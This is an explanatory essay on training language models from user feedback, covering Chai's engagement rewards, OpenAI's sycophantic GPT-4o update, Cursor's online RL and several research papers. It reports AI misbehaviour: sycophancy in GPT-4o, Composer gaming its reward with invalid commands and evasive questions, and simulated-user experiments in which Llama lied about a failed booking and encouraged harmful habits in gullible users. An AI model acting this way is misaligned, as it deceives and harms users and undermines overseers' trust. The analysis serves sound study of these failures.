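Teams that write advertisements are the exception, because they had clicks from the start and kept using them after RLHF became popular. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the spread of reinforcement learning in advertising to the success of RLHF, citing the 2017 and 2019 papers. Its model is trained to write text that gets a higher click-through rate than the advertisement a person wrote for the same product. *RELATE* (2026) adds conversion rate to its reward, which also covers the quality and variety of the text.

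## Do companies now train language models on their users' behaviour?

Some companies do, but they use quite different signals. Chai, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, has chosen its chatbot's replies by whether users kept talking. OpenAI has put thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into the rewards that train ChatGPT. Cursor, a code editor, trains its models on whether programmers accept their suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, called this approach unusual because most other providers trained on fixed data sets or the work of paid labellers. Of the three, only Chai made engagement its stated aim.

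### Rewarding a chatbot for engagement

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe experiments on Chai's app, where chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers thought paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would be slow and expensive, and that raters would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was, so they took their labels from users' behaviour instead.

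One label recorded whether the conversation went on. If a user received ten replies and then left, the researchers might mark the first eight as successes and the last two as failures. Another label marked a reply as a failure if the user had pressed the button that asks for a different one. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. Chai did not change the chatbot's own weights, though it planned to train both models later.

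The researchers ran a 30-day A/B test on new users, with a separate group for each reward model. The table compares these groups with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users replaced | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't replace the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
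| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that annoyed people hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. Chai could have picked the wrong model if it had judged only by conversation length, the chatbot's equivalent of watch time.

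The retention figures are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% rise would mean 13 were. Chai didn't publish the actual rate, and the paper still has blanks where some other numbers should be.

Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, which left the reward model little to learn from. Training it to predict a four-star rating lengthened conversations by 1.2%, give or take 2.5 points, and training it to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Training on users' behaviour lengthened conversations much more, but this measure favours a model trained to prolong them.

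Chai also got far more data from its users' behaviour than it could have bought. The improvement in conversation length grew by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data, and by about 5 points with each tenfold increase in the model's size.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer and come back are enjoying themselves. That is reasonable for an entertainment app, but nobody asked the users whether they were. Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model also applies here, because someone who finds a chatbot hard to leave may keep returning until they give it up entirely.

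### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. It withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in two posts. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains and tests new versions of the model.

OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, but with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles for its models, and whether users like it.

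The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how a small change in them could change which answer scores higher. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

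| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.66 |

With a weight of 20%, training favours the candid answer. At about 29%, it starts to favour the other answer, although people's opinions of the two haven't changed.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. The metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns".

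Some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who talk to each new model before launch, disagreed. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but several said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favourable reaction than to the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

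The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings produces a more agreeable model, which then scores well in a test that counts the same kind of ratings. Only the expert testers, who gave deliberate judgments, noticed that something was wrong.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

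Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

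This account comes from OpenAI, which gave no measurements of how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have mattered less than the attention to them suggests. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What OpenAI said it would aim for instead

The shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

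OpenAI didn't define long-term satisfaction, so outsiders can't easily check whether it kept the promise. It could survey people weeks later about whether ChatGPT's advice had helped, which would collect their deliberate judgments, or it could count return visits, as Netflix counts renewed subscriptions. Return visits would fall if people tired of the assistant, but people may well keep going back to one that flatters them.

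OpenAI was also vague about the behaviour it already measured. "Usage patterns" might mean how long people talk to ChatGPT, how often they come back, or which features they use. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, described the A/B tests as measuring engagement time, which is more specific than anything in OpenAI's posts. OpenAI listed usage as a metric for deciding what to launch, not as a reward in training, though such a metric can also move a product towards engagement over time.

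### Why acceptance works better for code

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as she types, and she presses the Tab key to accept it. In 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Its engineers wanted it to make fewer bad suggestions because these interrupt programmers' concentration.

One solution is a separate filter. An outside programmer found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, scored each situation with a simple model and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers instead trained the Tab model itself to stay silent when it was unlikely to be right. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

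$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model maximises its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor updates the model by a policy gradient, a method that raises or lowers the probability of each suggestion the model made in proportion to its reward:

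$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s,\theta)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The formula holds only if the current model $\pi$ chose the actions. Advertisers with old logs, where a different model chose the actions, correct for this by weighting each event, but Cursor releases the new model and collects fresh data. In 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

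The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people typed as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was fewer interruptions.

Acceptance is a good training signal for code suggestions because a programmer sees the whole suggestion before she accepts it, whereas a reader clicks on a headline before she has seen the story. The programmer also usually knows what she was about to write, so she can judge the suggestion at once. What she accepts is what she wanted, not a step towards it, and the reward includes a penalty for wasting her attention. Keeping her in the editor longer than she needs does not increase the reward.

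The signal still misses some mistakes, because a programmer may accept faulty code and find the problem a week later or never. Jain reports acceptance rates but no measure of the accepted code's quality.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor also offers Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, including reading files and running commands. Cursor can't judge from one keypress whether such a task went well. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. Cursor can ship a new version every five hours, after checking that it hasn't become worse on a set of tests.

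In A/B tests, edits by the new version of Composer stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor published no margins of error for these figures. Whether an edit survives is a better signal than whether the programmer accepted it, because she has had time to find the mistakes. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Response time affected users' behaviour at Chai, where researchers found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

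Composer learned to exploit the rewards in two ways. Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

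Jackson and colleagues argue that this sort of cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. In a simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, but real users complain, and each attempt helps engineers fix the reward. This is plausible where users can see the failure, as programmers often can. It is much less convincing for flattery, because users may like it.

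Cursor hasn't replaced its other training with users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated coding environments as the main way to train models like Composer, and Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the company removes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it, with automatic tests determining the reward. Nobody has to be asked whether the code works, but a company training a chatbot to give personal advice has no such tests.

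### Feedback in what people type

Most people who talk to a chatbot never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they often react in their next message by rephrasing the question or pointing out a mistake. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such reactions in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two public collections of conversations. One came from a website where people compare chatbots, and the other from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations.

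The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained a reaction to an earlier answer. Most of these reactions were complaints, and praise was rare. Some of the praise would also have been harmful to learn from, because some users of the comparison website had tricked a model into answering a request it should have refused, then praised it to encourage more.

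They then trained Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in several ways. The table shows the results of training with conversations from the second collection. GPT-4 marked the model's answers to one set of short questions and one set of long, complex requests.

| Training | Short questions | Complex requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Reward answers that users praised, penalise those they criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
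| Imitate a stronger model's answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Imitate a stronger model's answers to prompts that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but the stronger model also saw the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaints gave the best result on short questions and the worst on complex requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex requests were already clear, and that learning to guess unspoken wishes made the model follow instructions less closely. Directly rewarding praise and penalising complaints did little for Vicuna, though it helped another model, Mistral, on the short questions.

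The feedback data was also noisy. The program used to find feedback in unlabelled conversations caught only 36% of the feedback when tested on hand-labelled ones, and 61% of what it flagged was actually feedback. A better detector might have produced better training data. Still, collecting users' complaints is easier than learning from them, and the study's large gains came mainly from imitating a stronger model.

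### Models that learn to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns only from whether its audience prefers its text. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

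To measure the effect, they pitted each trained model against its untrained version and had another model, GPT-4o, look for misleading or harmful content.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
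| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. That is a real deterioration, but from a low rate, and Llama's rate fell in the same task. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading but hardly won more often, so the extra deception can't have done much to please buyers. For the sales and election tasks, the paper's abstract pairs gains with harms that came from different models or training methods, which makes the trade-off look clearer than it was.

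El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. The simulated audience was therefore a fair guide to which description people would choose, at least for this task. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and didn't spend any money.

### Manipulating the users who are easiest to please

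Williams, Carroll and colleagues found much worse behaviour when they trained a model on ratings from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they started with a version of Llama that had already had safety training, let it talk to the simulated users, trained it on their ratings, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They chose four situations in which they expected trouble.

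- In conversations that resembled therapy, users wanted support for harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage drug abuse, theft and violence.
- Users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users raised political topics, and the model learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

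The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the text no longer stated that they were gullible. An average over all users would hardly show such a change, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

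Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip instead.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the harm depends on how the researchers had them reward the model. The researchers admit that their set-up for the advice task is unrealistic. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also the main or only reward in training, whereas OpenAI combined them with several others. The researchers answer that a model can learn to target users who reward harmful answers even if only a small minority of users do so. The experiment supports that claim, but nobody knows how many real users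 would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit.

Williams and colleagues think paid raters are also open to manipulation, but harder to target. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user's messages reveal what she wants to hear. Raters lose some of this protection when they talk to the model themselves, because their messages then give it information about them.
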